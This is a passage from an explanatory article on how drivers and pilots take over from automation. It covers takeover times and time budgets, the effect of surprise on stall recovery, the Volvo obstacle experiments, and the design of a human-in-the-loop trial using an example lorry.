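| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | × 1.10 |
| Request includes a sound | −1.41 s | × 0.81 |
| Request includes a vibration | −1.41 s | × 0.84 |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | × 1.20 |
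| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not in the model |

The model's typical case has a mean of 2.15 seconds. In it, a Level 3 car makes an audible request in an urgent situation, and the driver is looking at a device that is not in their hands, with no other traffic to consider. Put the device in the driver's hand and add traffic, and the estimate becomes

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 seconds.

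Without urgency, the mean time to resume control rises to about 5.2 seconds. Conditions that raised the mean also tended to widen the spread between drivers, so slower drivers would be delayed more than these averages suggest.

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) describes a process that helps explain the effect of a handheld device. After a takeover request, the driver's hands, eyes and mind get ready at the same time, and the slowest of the three determines how long the driver takes. A driver who is eating may know exactly what to do before finding somewhere to put the food. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect from tasks that occupied only hearing or memory, which would be expected if drivers can drop such tasks while reaching for the wheel.

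Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, reached a compatible result from 42 papers. Tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and those that also occupied the hands lengthened it more. Individual experiments do not always agree. Gold and colleagues had half their drivers hold a tablet and half use one fixed in the centre console. They found no significant difference between the groups, but with only 28 drivers they could easily have missed one.

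The type of alert matters mainly because a driver looking at a screen can overlook a purely visual signal. Adding a sound or a vibration solves most of this problem. The large differences in the table and the figure for traffic each come from five or fewer studies, and the model's estimates are more modest. Zhang and colleagues concluded that new kinds of request would speed up takeovers only slightly, and that manufacturers would do better to prepare and train drivers.

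Drivers take longer to resume control in traffic because they have to look around before they can choose a safe action. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds probably underestimates how long drivers without recent practice take. Drivers responded about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, many of the 520 means include responses from drivers who had already taken over at least once that day. The owner of a new car might drive for months before the first urgent request.

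In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) found that all their drivers switched off the automation within ten seconds. The drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking at the moment of the request than with repeated exposure to requests.

#### Age

Evidence is mixed on whether older drivers take longer to resume control, although simple reaction time increases with age. Li and colleagues found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues compared age groups within six studies, in some of which the groups' average ages were around 20 and 70, and found no consistent effect. Across all the studies, older groups took somewhat longer, but they had also taken part in different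 kinds of experiments.

Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by being cautious, either taking over promptly even when they could wait or becoming less absorbed in the tablet. If so, an experiment that limited this compensation by requiring everyone to concentrate equally hard on a game might find a larger difference between age groups. Zhang and colleagues recommended testing people over 80, whom researchers had largely neglected.

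### Why a fast response does not justify a short budget

The time budget has one of the largest effects on takeover time, and drivers generally take longer when they have more time. When Wu and colleagues gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, the mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Shahini and colleagues tried 5, 8 and 10 seconds and measured 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds. Some of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list don't fit this pattern. Huang and Pitts found almost no difference between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds, and Clark and Feng's drivers were slightly faster with the longer budget. But the pattern appears in all the analyses by Zhang and colleagues.

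A takeover time reflects both how fast a driver can act and how fast the driver thinks it necessary to act, a distinction taken from research on braking in ordinary cars. People with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel.

Takeover time marks only the start of the driver's action, so a time budget must also leave enough time to steer or stop. Suppose a manufacturer tests a five-second budget, finds a mean takeover time of 2.1 seconds, and decides that three seconds would be adequate. That would leave an average of only 0.9 seconds to steer round the obstacle or stop. The drivers may also have been fast because they were under pressure and skipped checks they would otherwise have made. Takeover time does not measure whether such hurried drivers then do the right thing.

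Urgent tests also lower the average takeover time by removing the slowest drivers from the data. If the car will hit an obstacle five seconds after the takeover request, a driver who would have taken eight seconds crashes first and is typically left out of the mean. A short average is therefore partly a result of the short time budget it is supposed to justify.

The 25.7 seconds from Eriksson and Stanton's experiment does not measure the time a driver requires, so a manufacturer would also be wrong to conclude from it that every handover needs half a minute. To find out whether a time budget is sufficient, a tester has to give drivers that much time, in the situation where the car will use it, and see whether they reach a safe outcome.

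Response time rises with the time budget, but the rate is uncertain. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, cite an estimate by McDonald and colleagues that each additional second of budget adds 0.27 seconds to takeover time. On that estimate, drivers would have almost three quarters of any extra time left for the manoeuvre. But in most of the underlying experiments, the request came when the hazard was already visible, often with a budget of about seven seconds, so the relationship may not hold for earlier requests.

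An experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues suggests that giving drivers more time to take over may not make them respond more slowly. They tested 48 drivers on a track, 33 of whom had been using a simulated autopilot for half an hour. The request to take over came either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach a stationary balloon car. With either warning time, drivers took similar amounts of time to look up, put the tablet or magazine aside, place their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation.

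The display may be one reason, because both groups saw the same red bar shrink over six seconds and could not see most of the difference between their time budgets. If drivers respond according to how urgent the situation seems, a manufacturer could give them a long time budget and still get a prompt response by showing a short countdown. The experiment did not test this explanation, since every driver with the autopilot had the same display.

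### Fixed and adaptive budgets

Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding within a few seconds of one another and a minority forming a long tail of much slower responses. The number of drivers who would need more than a given time budget depends on the length of that tail and must be calculated separately.

Studies often give drivers seven seconds to resume control, but that doesn't show seven seconds is enough. Researchers have recommended between 5 and 15 seconds, partly because they tested different people in different situations and partly because they disagreed about what counts as a good outcome. Some wanted drivers to avoid a collision, while others also wanted them to be comfortable. The suitable time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

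Liang and colleagues therefore propose an *adaptive* budget, which the car would calculate for each handover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The prediction would be based on the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and feet, and where the driver is looking. The buffer is extra time for the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. A driver watching the empty road would get a fairly short time budget, and a driver holding a tablet in dense traffic would get a longer one.

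Liang and colleagues suggested a buffer size by subtracting the takeover times in ten experiments from the time budgets those experiments recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

That inference is weak, because researchers could recommend only what they had tried. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Six of those eight tested nothing above eight seconds. If the researchers had tested 12 seconds, some might have recommended it, and the average buffer would have been longer. Li and colleagues tested the question more directly. They compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds and found that four was the shortest to meet the collision rate they had set in advance.

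The formula also has a circularity to overcome, since the predicted takeover time depends on the budget. Take the estimate of 0.27 seconds per additional second, and assume that drivers take 2.10 seconds when they have five, as in Gold and colleagues' experiment. For a budget of *T* seconds, the expected takeover time is then 0.75 + 0.27*T*. A designer who wants a four-second buffer might simply add four to 2.10 and set the budget at 6.1 seconds. But drivers with 6.1 seconds would take about 2.4, leaving a buffer of only 3.7. Solving

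*T* = 0.75 + 0.27*T* + 4

gives a budget of 6.5 seconds instead. The correction is small in this example, and it would be larger if drivers slowed down more as their budgets grew.

Predicting an individual driver's response is harder. Liang and colleagues describe signals of visual attention as ready for use, but in their own comparison of possible inputs they class the evidence for these signals as "emerging" and note that poor light or an obstructed view can stop the cameras from working reliably. An error would be most dangerous when the car wrongly identifies a driver as alert, because that driver would get less time than under a generous fixed time budget. The car can lengthen the budget only if it identifies the problem early enough, as it can with a motorway exit on the map. It cannot give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle that its sensors detect five seconds away.

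### Can a request come too early?

Liang and colleagues also argue that too much time makes a handover worse. They draw the relationship as an upside-down U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, reach a peak and then gradually decline. One reason they give is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Long handovers may also be inefficient and annoying, and drivers who always have plenty of time may become complacent.

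There is good evidence that drivers take over more successfully when a short time budget is lengthened. In the Stanford simulator, drivers given two seconds crashed and those given five did not, and several other experiments found better results with longer budgets. There is some evidence that the benefit levels off. The Stanford drivers steered about as steadily with five seconds as with eight, and Wan and Wu, who tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, considered 10 seconds acceptable.

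The evidence for an actual decline is much weaker. Liang and colleagues call the curve qualitative and have not fitted it to data. Their outcome measure includes comfort and satisfaction as well as safety, and they assume that safety stays high after the peak, so the falling part of the curve mainly represents drivers liking the handover less. Even this decline in satisfaction is uncertain, because Yin and Pan found that elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15, and the Stanford drivers felt more comfortable with eight seconds than with five.

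Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts for the false-alarm argument, but that experiment gave drivers four or seven seconds to take over, so it could not have shown how drivers treat a request that comes half a minute early. The Stanford experiment offers slight support for the argument. Some drivers given eight seconds could not yet see the roadworks and were confused about why the car had handed over, though they all drove through safely.

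Pipkorn and colleagues provide the best evidence against harm from an early request. Drivers given 18 seconds' warning braked earlier than those given 9, some before the obstacle came into view, and nobody in either group hit it. But only 16 people received the early request, and each met the obstacle once. A driver who gets early requests every day and rarely sees a reason for them might learn to ignore them over several months, which an experiment with one critical event per person cannot detect. Liang and colleagues recommend simulator experiments with time budgets from very short to excessively long. To test the false-alarm argument, researchers would also need to give the same drivers early requests repeatedly over a long period.

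## Do people who respond in time also do the right thing?

Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, whatever that input achieves. A driver who steers round an obstacle after two seconds has the same takeover time as one who swerves into the crash barrier after two seconds. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British project on driverless cars, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson. In it, drivers reacted to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than in manual driving, because they were less aware of the situation.

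Pilots provide more detailed evidence because airlines train them in written emergency procedures, and researchers can compare each of a pilot's actions with the procedure.

### Practised emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, worked with two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, to test 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release about their 2013 paper, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practised. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

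Geven attributes the errors to ordinary drills, which don't make pilots recognise the emergency for themselves. Pilots who know what is coming, and when, can practise a procedure without having to work out which one they need. But the unfamiliar emergencies were unexpected and also showed different signs of trouble from the practised ones, so some of the errors may have come from the strange signs alone. Real failures usually have both features, so the result is still a good reason for caution when judging a crew by its performance in drills.

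The FAA ran a larger test with 45 airline pilots, all qualified on the Boeing 737. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) mainly compared computer models of how the aircraft behaves in a stall, but it also included a stall that the pilots did not expect. The researchers had briefed every pilot on the recovery procedure. Its most important step is to push the nose down and keep it down until the stall warning stops. The pilot should level the wings and adjust the thrust only after that. This fairly new procedure had replaced one that taught pilots to add power and lose as little height as possible.

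The pilots flew an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington on autopilot, expecting to break off the landing at 480 feet and climb away by hand. At 2,100 feet, the researchers introduced a tailwind that grew to 74 knots in five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Afterwards, all 45 pilots agreed that the event had surprised them.

Ten of the 45 pilots followed the procedure correctly throughout. Thirty-four handled the thrust acceptably, but only 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped. All 45 recovered, so a test that recorded only whether the aircraft crashed would have shown no problem, but the recoveries differed greatly. One pilot who followed the procedure lost 610 feet and never banked as far as 15 degrees. Another raised the nose, rolled to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet, in an event that began about 1,950 feet above the ground. This pilot said "get the nose down, get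 the nose down" during the recovery without doing it, and afterwards could not explain why.

The scoring was strict and the tailwind extreme, and some pilots may have fallen back on the older technique they had used for years. Even when the researchers announced the stalls in training, many pilots were not proficient on their first attempt. So the figure of ten in 45 is good evidence that a briefing does not guarantee correct action, but it does not show how much of the trouble came from surprise.

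### The same stall, announced and unannounced

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of surprise. It included a control condition, in which pilots met the same stall without surprise, and a *manipulation check*, a measurement confirming that the surprise condition did surprise pilots. They pointed out that the FAA study had no control condition and that Casner's team had not reported a manipulation check.

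Twenty airline pilots practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator, with feedback from an instructor. Each pilot then met one particular stall twice, once announced and once as a surprise. For the announced stall, the researchers said that something would stall the aircraft when it passed a landmark. As a cover story for the surprise stall, they had told the pilots that the second half of the session would be about illusions of movement, and they now asked them to climb over a landmark and pay attention to how the climb felt. Just before the landmark, they asked for a rating on a sickness scale mounted low down beside the throttles, and the stall began while the pilot was looking at it. Half the pilots had the announced stall first, so practice could not explain the difference between the two.

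The researchers scored each recovery from the simulator's data against four criteria based on the FAA's procedure.

| Criterion | Pilots who met it, announced (of 20) | Pilots who met it, unannounced (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle at least two seconds before using the control column or pedals | 11 | 6 |
| Start by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs at the same time | 16 | 6 |
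| Push down promptly and for long enough, without setting off the stall warning again | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

No pilot met more criteria when surprised. Six met the same number, six met one fewer, and eight met two or three fewer. The pilots also took longer to respond, 4.1 seconds on average instead of 2.0.

Some of that delay came from the sickness scale, since a pilot who is looking away from the instruments will respond late even without a cover story. Distraction is a less obvious explanation for doing things in the wrong order, where performance fell most, but it may have contributed. The stall was slightly lopsided, so one wing dropped if the pilot was slow to act, and a dropping wing tempts a pilot to correct the roll first.

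Even in the announced stall, about half of the pilots missed each of three criteria, so their short practice had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that better-trained pilots might resist surprise. Every pilot also recovered without approaching a critical safety limit. The experiment shows that surprise makes pilots depart from a procedure they have just practised, but it doesn't show how often doing so would cause an accident.

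### Replacing a wrong picture

Landman and colleagues explain the result using *frames*, mental structures that group related knowledge and procedures. A pilot interprets the instruments through whichever frame is active. When the readings no longer fit, the pilot has to notice the mismatch, drop the frame and find another before the right procedure comes to mind. This *reframing* takes effort and may fail, leaving the pilot confused or with a new frame that is also wrong. Someone who expects a stall can reframe in advance, which is probably one reason why pilots' responses looked so good in Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX.

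The pilots' comments fit this account. One had pictured the task ahead differently and "had to switch". Several said they had left "performance mode" because they believed a new phase of the experiment had begun. Surprise lengthens the time condition's *U*, the time needed to understand the situation, and makes the choice that follows more likely to be wrong.

However, reframing does not explain everything. The pilot in the FAA study who kept repeating the correct instruction evidently had the right frame. Stress or an old habit may have stopped him from acting on it, so a clearer display might not have helped.

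Surprise also differs from *startle*, a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Inside Science gives the example of lightning during a flight through a storm, which can startle a crew without surprising them. An autopilot that suddenly switches itself off can do both, and a slow fault may surprise a pilot without startling them. Startle sharply raises stress, which can impair thinking and movement, whereas surprise gives the person a puzzle to solve. In practice, the effects may look alike. EASA warns that either can lead pilots to discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

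On scales from 0 to 10, Landman's pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 in the announced stall and 8.4 in the unannounced one. Their startle ratings rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3, and their anxiety did not rise significantly. A crew in a real stall would probably be far more frightened, so the experiment may underestimate how badly people perform when they are both surprised and afraid.

Making an alarm louder gets operators' attention sooner, but it also startles them more and does nothing to correct any misunderstanding of the situation.

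### Steering after a takeover

Drivers have simpler controls than pilots, but they may have been paying no attention before the request. Researchers distinguish three states. A driver is *in the loop* when controlling the car and monitoring the road, *on the loop* when only monitoring, and *out of the loop* when no longer monitoring, even with a hand on the wheel. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) takes these definitions from work led by Natasha Merat, which treats the states as points along a continuum.

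A person can take the wheel in two seconds and still not be fully back in the loop. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied this in a driving simulator. The automation switched off at regular intervals in one condition, and after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time in the other. According to Venturer, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds at 70 mph before their position in the lane was stable again. That is more than ten times the average takeover time, and at that speed a car travels over a kilometre in 35 seconds.

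The figure depends on what the researchers measured. Merat and colleagues also give about 15 seconds in their summary, based on eye movements as well as the behaviour of the car. A driver who wanders a little within the lane is not necessarily in danger. The longer figure matters most when the driver will soon have to steer precisely. If a car hands over just before a sharp bend or a narrow lane through roadworks, the driver may take control in time and still steer badly through it.

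Urgent takeovers also produce rough manoeuvres. Pipkorn and colleagues note that problems in the BMW experiment, which gave drivers five or seven seconds to take over, included cars leaving their lane and accelerations two to three times as high as in manual driving. Much of this may happen because drivers run short of time, not because they misunderstand the situation. Drivers who must first put down a tablet and find the wheel have less time left for the manoeuvre, so they make it later and more sharply. If that is the main cause, giving drivers more time should largely fix the problem. It would help less if a driver had enough time but misunderstood what was happening.

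### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes an example of such a misunderstanding. Researchers at Volvo Cars had 106 employees supervise a car on a test track, as they would a Level 2 system. The car steered and kept its distance from a car ahead almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car ahead swerved aside to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, which the test car would reach in about three seconds.

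In the first experiment, which had 30 drivers, the car braked by itself. Only one driver had started to steer before the car braked, and one was asleep. In the next two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle although they were looking at it.

Volvo's team had tried to prevent this. Reminders that appeared when drivers looked away for too long worked well at keeping their eyes on the road. Sixty of the 76 drivers had also been trained, either in a half-hour lesson or at the track. The training explained that the car would not detect some obstacles and included examples on video. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed. The other 16 drivers read a short manual instead, and the car drifted out of its lane halfway through their drive. Six of them did nothing about the drift, and five hit the rubbish bag 15 minutes later.

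Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of them crashed (30 per cent), compared with 12 of the 46 who had no such rule (26 per cent). Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision. The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the rule, but Pipkorn and colleagues analysed the same 76 drives and found that it did not make drivers steer earlier.

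Their analysis also helps show where the response went wrong. From video, they coded when each driver first seemed to recognise that something was unusual. Drivers who trusted the car to deal with the obstacle did so a median of 7.6 seconds before reaching it, about the same as the 7.3 seconds for drivers with little trust. But the trusting drivers began to steer only 1.1 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. All 21 drivers who crashed had trusted the car, and about half of them never steered.

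In interviews, drivers who crashed often said that they expected the car to act, or realised too late that it would not. One was about to steer round the bag but held back, thinking that the car would do it. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have affected their ratings. Some may also have looked towards the obstacle without noticing it. Several who crashed said that they did not notice it until the car ahead moved away, even though video showed them looking in its direction when it first came into view. Among the trusting drivers, those who crashed also seemed to react later than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Expecting the car to act is the better-supported explanation for the group as a whole, but it may not hold for every driver.

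The crash rate itself should not be applied to ordinary roads. The drivers knew they were in a test, and a few said hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Fewer people might wait for the car to act if the obstacle were a real lorry. On the other hand, the drivers had only half an hour to learn to trust the car, while an owner may have seen it drive faultlessly for months.

#### What a takeover request changes

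Volvo's experiments had no group of drivers in manual control, so on their own they can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. The later track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues is a useful comparison because it used the same manoeuvre and an inflatable car. Its takeover requests came 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. Fifteen drivers had only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves steering to the driver. None of them crashed, and neither did any of the 33 who received a takeover request.

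In Volvo's earlier experiments, eight of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car hit it. If the 33 drivers with a request had run the same risk, the chance that all of them would avoid it would be

(22/30)³³ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 28,000. The two sets of drivers took part in separate studies, so other differences may have contributed, but luck is a very unlikely explanation.

A request to take over removes the doubt about who is driving. Volvo's supervising drivers got no such request. After the car ahead swerved, they had about three seconds to conclude from their own car's inaction that they had to take over, and to act. A designer who relies on people to supervise near-perfect automation relies on them to draw that conclusion every time. The pilots in the stall experiments, by contrast, knew that they had to fly the aircraft, and their stall warning worked, but many still did the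 wrong thing first.

### Hockey players in a Level 3 car

People also differ in how well they take over, and ordinary tests may not identify those who will struggle. Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes a simulator study of ice hockey players with a history of concussions or repeated blows to the head. The study compared them with people of about the same age who did not play high-contact sports. Each group had 17 people, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Self-Driving Cars Might Not Be Safe For Everyone, Study Says*.

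During a one-hour session in a simulated Level 3 car, the players succeeded in 81 per cent of takeovers and the comparison group in 93 per cent. The players took control more slowly and then kept successful control for less time. They also had more trouble answering questions about the traffic after a takeover, such as whether more cars would appear or whether they needed to slow down. Yet they did no worse on cognitive tests and reported no more mental strain. If the result holds up, a general test of mental ability would be a poor way to decide who can safely use such a car.

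The sample leaves a lot of room for chance. Neither 81 nor 93 per cent of 17 is a whole number of people, so the drivers must have made several takeovers each. Researchers learn less from repeated attempts by one person than from the same number of attempts by different people, because someone who fails once is more likely to fail again. Two players who failed every time could create most of the 12-point gap. In the extreme case, where each driver always succeeds or always fails, a rough 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 10 points in the hockey players' favour to 34 points in the comparison group's favour. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, by an amount that depends on how consistent each driver was.

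Even a firm difference would not show that head injuries caused it, because hockey players may differ from other people their age in driving experience, sleep or willingness to take risks. The study is a good reason to run a larger one and to include people with a history of head injury, but not to tell any individual that they cannot use a Level 3 car. Manufacturers should also look at the comparison group, who had no such history and still failed in 7 per cent of takeovers.

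### Measuring takeover quality

Collisions are the most direct measure of a bad takeover, but a small trial may have none even when people handle the situation badly. Neither stall experiment had a crash. The 33 drivers who received a request all avoided the inflatable car, which is a good result, but if the true crash rate were 9 per cent, a group of that size would still have about a 4 per cent chance of having no crashes.

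Researchers can get more information from each run by measuring how close the car came to a collision. They often use *time to collision*, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 20 metres from a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second has one second left. The lowest value during a run distinguishes a driver who steered away early from one who escaped at the last moment. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent simulator study, found significantly lower times to collision with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and drivers also began their manoeuvres later. A trial should apply the measure to all the traffic, because a driver who swerves into the oncoming lane may keep well clear of the obstacle but narrowly miss a bus.

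Measures of stability describe how smoothly the person controls the vehicle. For cars, they include variation in lane position, the number of steering corrections and the peak acceleration. They can detect control problems that last long after the takeover time has ended, as in Merat's simulator. But a smooth response is not always a good one, because a driver may need to brake as hard as possible. Altitude loss is a similarly imperfect measure of stall recovery, because the modern procedure deliberately gives up height to get the wing flying again. Rewarding pilots for losing the least height could therefore favor the old technique. Schroeder and colleagues reported altitude loss only as a rough measure of overall performance.

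Researchers need to decide in advance which actions count as correct. Landman's four criteria are a good model because a computer could score them from the recorded data, without an observer's opinion. Setting the thresholds still involves some judgement. The FAA study failed pilots who pressed a rudder pedal by an inch or more during the stall warning, and it acknowledges that the inch was arbitrary. Researchers can address this by reporting the result for each step, as both studies did, so readers can see whether people failed on a detail or on the action that matters most.

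None of these measures directly shows what the person understood. A driver may avoid an obstacle by luck, or by copying the car ahead. To test *situation awareness*, researchers ask people what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. In a *freeze probe*, they stop the simulation without warning, hide the scene and ask these questions. The answers do not depend on hindsight, but the method interrupts the task and may teach participants what to look out for. Asking questions after the run avoids the interruption but relies more on memory. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but a person who has missed something important may not know it. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, an experiment with 15 drivers, combined freeze probes, self-ratings and measures of performance so that a weakness in one method would not decide the result.

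The choice of questions matters as much as the method. Many of the Volvo drivers who crashed could probably have said that there was a bag in the road and that they were approaching it, but they would have answered wrongly if asked what the car was going to do.

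## How is a trial with real operators designed?

Poor design can make a human-in-the-loop trial fail. If testers leave out some of the alerts, recruit the wrong people or hint at what is coming, they will measure a response that the system's real users would not give.

Suppose a manufacturer has built a lorry with conditional automation for motorways. The driver may do paperwork on a tablet while the lorry drives itself at 80 km/h. The lorry cannot steer through roadworks, so it signals the driver to take over ten seconds, or about 220 metres, before the first cone. The manufacturer wants to know whether ordinary lorry drivers will get through the roadworks safely.

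### Starting from the fault

The cause of a handover may also set off other alerts, which a test that only plays the takeover tone would miss. Here, the lorry's camera loses track of the lane because temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones. The lane-departure warning needs the same lines, so it shuts down too, with its own chime and message. The driver hears two chimes and has two messages to read, and the less important one may come first. Boeing left out this kind of complication when its 737 MAX tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor. The lorry's testers should feed the confusing camera images into its real software, which will then produce every alert that follows from them, including any that the engineers have forgotten.

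A fault also has effects after the handover. *Flight Simulation Scenarios for Commercial Pilot Training and Crew State Monitoring* (Comstock, Prinzel and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated NASA flight in which the aircraft lost hydraulic pressure and anti-skid braking after leaving Memphis, so the crew later had to think about stopping distances on a runway with poor braking. In the lorry, the lane-departure warning stays off while the driver steers through a narrow lane, where it would help most.

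Pipkorn and colleagues wanted their zone of traffic cones to resemble real roadworks and require precise steering, but not to force anyone into an emergency manoeuvre. A robot drove the car ahead along a fixed path at set speeds, so that it revealed the cones in much the same way each time. Events that depend on timing can easily go wrong. In NASA's first study, another aircraft was supposed to cross the runway just before the crew landed, but in a few runs it was still in the way when the crew touched down. For the second study, the researchers parked a fire engine at the edge of the runway instead. A few practice runs with people whose results will not count can reveal such problems.

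### Who should take part?

Participants should be naive and should resemble the people who will use the system. A person can meet one condition without the other. For example, GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (Publication 23, 2025) allows manufacturers to treat production test pilots as naive if they have not yet used the new system. But these pilots check newly built aircraft for a living, so they are not typical of airline crews.

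For certification tests, GAMA ranks pilots who work for airlines and other operators first, followed by customer-support pilots and then production test pilots, preferably with airline experience. Development test pilots come last, and those who helped to design the system or write the scenario should not take part. During early development, GAMA suggests roughly the reverse order, though airline pilots move up if the purpose is to check assumptions about users.

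The guide also recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000. The group should include captains and first officers and, where practical, people from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. If the test involves reaching the controls, it should also include people about 5 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in tall. GAMA advises against selecting by age alone, since older pilots tend to have more experience.

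Driving researchers often recruit from their own companies and universities. The Volvo and BMW experiments used company employees. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a simulator study of 24 students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, aged 23 to 36, and notes that such a uniform group limits how far the results apply. In *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021) raise the possibility of testing only less skilled drivers, who might give different results from average ones. That would be a demanding test, but they point out that "less skilled" is hard to define.

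The lorry manufacturer recruits drivers from several haulage firms. It includes drivers who have just qualified, drivers with decades of experience, and some who read the display in their second language. It excludes its own test drivers and anyone who has tried a prototype.

### Training without a hint

GAMA wants pilots to have enough training before the test that nobody can blame a design problem on poor preparation. But the training must not dwell on one alert, or the pilots will expect that failure. This suits aviation, where manufacturers may assume that airlines train and check their crews. Many car drivers, however, receive only limited information about their car's automation, such as the owner's manual, as Westerhuis and colleagues note. Giving test drivers an hour of instruction from an engineer would make the system look better than it will be in service, unless every buyer gets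 the same instruction.

The lorry manufacturer plans to give its customers a 20-minute video, so the participants watch that video and practise the controls while parked. The video lists roadworks, heavy rain and the end of the motorway among the reasons for a takeover request, and the instructor adds nothing about them.

People who know they are in a trial expect something to happen, but researchers can draw their attention elsewhere. Pipkorn and colleagues told their drivers that the purpose was to evaluate their experience of automated driving in traffic jams. Landman, Mol and colleagues, in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises*, had a harder task, because their 40 airline pilots had just spent the session practising stalls. To take the pilots' minds off stalling, the researchers first gave them an unexpected warning that the aircraft was too close to the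 ground. On the next flight, they told the pilots to climb to 6,000 feet and then turn north. At 3,000 feet, while the pilot was looking away to adjust the autopilot, a gust stalled the aircraft. Afterwards, the researchers had the pilots rate their surprise, to check that the stall had surprised them.

In the lorry trial, the cover story is a comparison of two paperwork apps, and the distraction is a dispatcher's phone call about a changed delivery. A false alarm from the automation would be a poor distraction, because the request before the roadworks would no longer be the driver's first.

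The dispatcher is a *confederate*, someone who knows the plan and plays a part in it. GAMA accepts a confederate as the second pilot if the test mainly concerns one pilot's tasks and the certification authority agrees. The same confederate can fly with three to five participants in turn. Comstock and colleagues used this arrangement in their second study and found that the confederate had to help with the normal tasks without helping too much with a problem whose answer he or she already knew. For realistic problem-solving, they judged two real crew members "far better". The lorry's dispatcher has a smaller role but could still give the event away by falling silent just before the roadworks, so the manufacturer fixes the words and timing of the call.

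### Waiting for attention to drift

A driver who has just watched a training video and switched on the automation will probably watch it closely, so testers need to know what happens after that caution has worn off. *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (2023) describes 21 people who rode in an apparently automated car on a German motorway for 50 minutes on each of three consecutive days. Within each ride, they spent a growing share of the time looking away from the road, and their longest glance away also grew. They would have been more watchful at a handover five minutes into the ride than at one near the end.

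It's less clear that longer periods of automation make the response itself worse. The drivers on the German motorway took about 5.6 seconds to respond to routine requests, and their response time did not change within a ride. Pipkorn and colleagues cite simulator studies in which longer automation led to slower responses and more uncontrolled manoeuvres, but also one that found no effect. In their own experiment, drivers switched off the automation well before the cones after both 4.5 and 14 minutes, but both periods are short compared with a lorry driver's shift.

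Since the evidence is mixed, the lorry manufacturer cautiously chooses a long drive, with 90 minutes before the request. With another hour per driver for the briefing, training and interview, 59 drivers would take almost 150 hours and produce only 59 handovers that count.

### The first handover and the later ones

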